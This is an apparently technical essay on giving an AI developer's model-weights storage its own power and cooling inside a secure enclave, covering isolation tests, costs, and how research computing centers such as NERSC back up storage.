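The emergency power-off, a safety device that is easy to overlook, lets staff or firefighters cut the electricity to a room at once, and a single circuit may disconnect both supplies. Testing it is also disruptive. According to NREL's *Recent Outages* (2024), the US energy laboratory had to verify its power-off system as the last step in expanding its data center from 5 to 7.5 megawatts. If the parameter store has its own power-off circuit, tests in the main hall need not affect it.

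Maintenance on systems other than power can also cause a shared failure. Berkeley Lab reported that routine fire protection work caused a major unplanned outage in its data center, and that its computing clusters would take a long time to recover. The parameter store therefore needs its own fire detectors and sprinkler valves, or at least a way to keep a false alarm in the hall from shutting it down.

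Hiring two maintenance companies would reduce the risk of making the same mistake on both supplies, but it would also double the number of outsiders who know the store's layout. One crew can service both supplies safely if it works on them on different days and staff run the store on the first supply at full load before the crew starts on the second.

A parameter store with its own power and cooling can still fail along with the rest of the data center, because both sets of supplies are on the same site and exposed to the same floods and attacks. The store therefore still needs off-site copies.

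### Testing that the store is really separate

Two systems that are separate in the drawings may not be separate once built. Uptime Institute says that builders execute more than 85 percent of data center designs incorrectly. The institute sells inspections, so it benefits from a high figure, but a single wrongly connected cable would be enough to undo the separation. Four tests can find such errors.

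1. **Full-load transfer.** Staff disconnect one supply while the store is writing a checkpoint at full speed, then reconnect it and repeat the test with the other. If the store is not yet full, electric heaters can make up the missing load. Each supply must carry everything alone for several hours, since a weak battery may pass a test that lasts only a minute. For generators, SF Compute requires tests every week to every month and a load test once a year.
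2. **Loss of all site power.** Staff open the main breakers, so that only the store's batteries remain. This resembles the "pull the plug" test with which Uptime Institute ends its certification of a new building. Staff then check every lock, camera, alarm and network link. Often the problem is a small machine that nobody thought of, such as a login server in the main hall without which nobody can open the store's files.
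3. **Loss of cooling.** Staff stop the main cooling plant, then one of the store's two air conditioners. The other must hold the temperature steady until the walls and racks have stopped warming, which may take hours. The test belongs in the hottest month, when the outdoor unit works least well.
4. **Restoring a checkpoint with the main plant off.** Staff read a complete checkpoint, verify its signature and ask the key service to decrypt a test file. Loading the checkpoint itself would take at least 73 accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, and about 130 kilowatts. Loading the 2 TB finished model takes only 11. Two approved, air-cooled servers with eight accelerators each could do this on a rented generator.

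The second test is the most expensive because it stops the accelerators, but operators can run it during maintenance that already requires stopping them. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, has to shut down most of its systems at least every three years to service its power equipment, according to Hartman-Baker's *NERSC Sitewide Power Outage, January 27-February 1, 2025*. Operators should run this test for the first time before the site opens, so that they don't have to wait as long as three years for a result.

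A fault in the switch to backup power can stay hidden until an outage. According to the University of Arizona's *Scheduled Power Outage for Computer Center Mar. 13-14* (2025), a fault kept the emergency generator from taking over when utility power failed in July 2024. The last step of the repair, planned for March 2025, required another shutdown.

Tests can also cause damage, as Michigan State's experience shows. Before each test, the operator should confirm that another site has a recent checkpoint. Staff should test one supply at a time before cutting all the power.

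### Is it worth the cost?

A separate supply adds batteries, air conditioners and breakers that somebody has to maintain. Suppose it costs $2 million to install. The cost of a data center without its computers is commonly put at roughly $10 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for the 100-megawatt site, so the separate supply would add 0.2 percent.

That comparison shows that the supply is affordable, not that it is worth buying. A storage failure that idles 50,000 accelerators for a day wastes 1.2 million accelerator-hours, or $2.4 million at $2 per hour, so preventing one such failure would pay for the installation. But the operator could prevent many of the same failures for much less money by connecting the store to the site's general UPS and generators. The separate supply adds protection only when this shared backup fails. If it prevents one lost day every ten years, it pays for itself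 in about eight years, before maintenance. If it prevents one every 50 years, the saved time alone never justifies the expense. The operator would then have to justify it by the value of keeping the keys and alarms working, which is harder to price.

Separate power and cooling require more openings in the walls, but the openings are small enough to be a minor problem. A 13-kilowatt supply at 415 volts needs only about 18 amperes, so each cable is thinner than a garden hose. Each air conditioner needs two narrow refrigerant pipes and a drain. Together, the cables, pipes and drains are far smaller than the ducts that need bars under the ICD 705 specification. Cables and pipes can still carry signals out, but filters for 13 kilowatts are small and inexpensive compared with those for a whole hall. The batteries and outdoor units can be outside the protected area, so most maintenance happens there.

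Giving a parameter store its own power and cooling also partly answers the question Thiergart and colleagues leave open about equipment shared by several Red Zones, because the store then shares neither with another zone.

Moving storage away from the accelerators could slow down checkpoints, which is why AMD recommends flash drives among the compute racks. The number of network links limits the speed, though, rather than a hundred meters of fiber. Saving 14 TB in 60 seconds takes about 1,900 gigabits per second, or five links of 400 gigabits per second. If the racks save to their own flash first, a copy every 19 minutes needs only about 100 gigabits per second, so one such link is more than enough. The only real constraint is the SL5 draft's limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave. It would block these transfers if the store were outside the enclave, so the store can have separate power and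 cooling but has to be inside.

The hardest objection to answer is that a separate supply for the store does not protect the unencrypted running copy, which a thief may find an easier target. An operator worried mainly about theft should first spend money on isolating the accelerators' memory and controlling who can touch the accelerators. The supply still helps a little against theft because it keeps the key service and alarms working during an outage, but its main benefits are protection against damage and faster recovery.

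### Who separates storage today

Research computing centers have long given storage better backup power than processors. In a 2012 mailing-list discussion titled *Mark Hahn's Beowulf/Cluster/HPC mini-FAQ for newbies & some further thoughts*, one administrator wrote that his organization put its storage on a UPS but not its compute nodes. Another wrote that their Australian center did the same for most of its systems because the local grid was reliable and a larger UPS would have cost too much.

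The arrangement has worked as intended in at least one outage. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Power Outage Impacts Data Center Services* describes how a UPS with no generator ran out of battery, and the compute nodes of several research clusters went down. The clusters' storage and management machines were on a second UPS that had a generator, and the university expected them to be unaffected.

NERSC follows a similar approach. Hartman-Baker announced that during the 2025 maintenance, the Perlmutter supercomputer would have no power for three days while the archive and the main shared file system stayed on generators. The center used the time to check the shared file system for damage, after an error that may have indicated corruption in two deleted files. NERSC's *Resiliency Planning* tells researchers they may still be able to archive data when the compute nodes are down.

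An earlier outage at NERSC shows the limits of this backup. In October 2019, the local utility cut the power to prevent wildfires. The trade magazine DCD reported that the center's backup power was far too small for its 3.9-megawatt supercomputer, Cori, but enough for the network and some file systems. Staff had about five hours' warning, and shutting down Cori took two to three hours. No data was lost, but the generators' small tanks needed refilling every six to eight hours, and the file systems did not stay on throughout. A DCD report from the time quotes Glenn K. Lockwood, then a systems architect at the center, as saying that staff were powering off all the file systems, about 34 hours after he had written that the center was running on generators alone.

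These centers give storage a better supply, but not necessarily an independent one. Their storage may share rooms, cooling and switchgear with everything else.

There is less evidence from AI companies. AMD advises reserving UPS protection for core systems, which favors storage but doesn't require separate equipment for it. SF Compute requires N+1 generators, UPS and cooling for the whole site, treats 2N as optional, and has no special rule for storage. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has a separate storage building that is five football fields long, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. Glenn K. Lockwood says a third large building there houses the water cooling. Microsoft has not said whether the storage has its own power and cooling.

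Uptime Institute's tiers do not single out storage either, and the physical security rules in the SL5 draft do not require a separate power supply for storage. There appears to be no public record of an AI developer that gives its parameter store fully independent power and cooling, or of a standard that requires it.

ASHRAE recommends designing power and cooling as one interdependent system, which encourages engineers to connect everything to the same plant and could make parameter stores with their own power and cooling rarer. But ASHRAE also reports growing use of factory-built modules that combine power, cooling and computers, which could make such stores easier to build. An operator could order the parameter store as one of these modules, with its own batteries and air conditioners, and test it at the factory before connecting it to the site.
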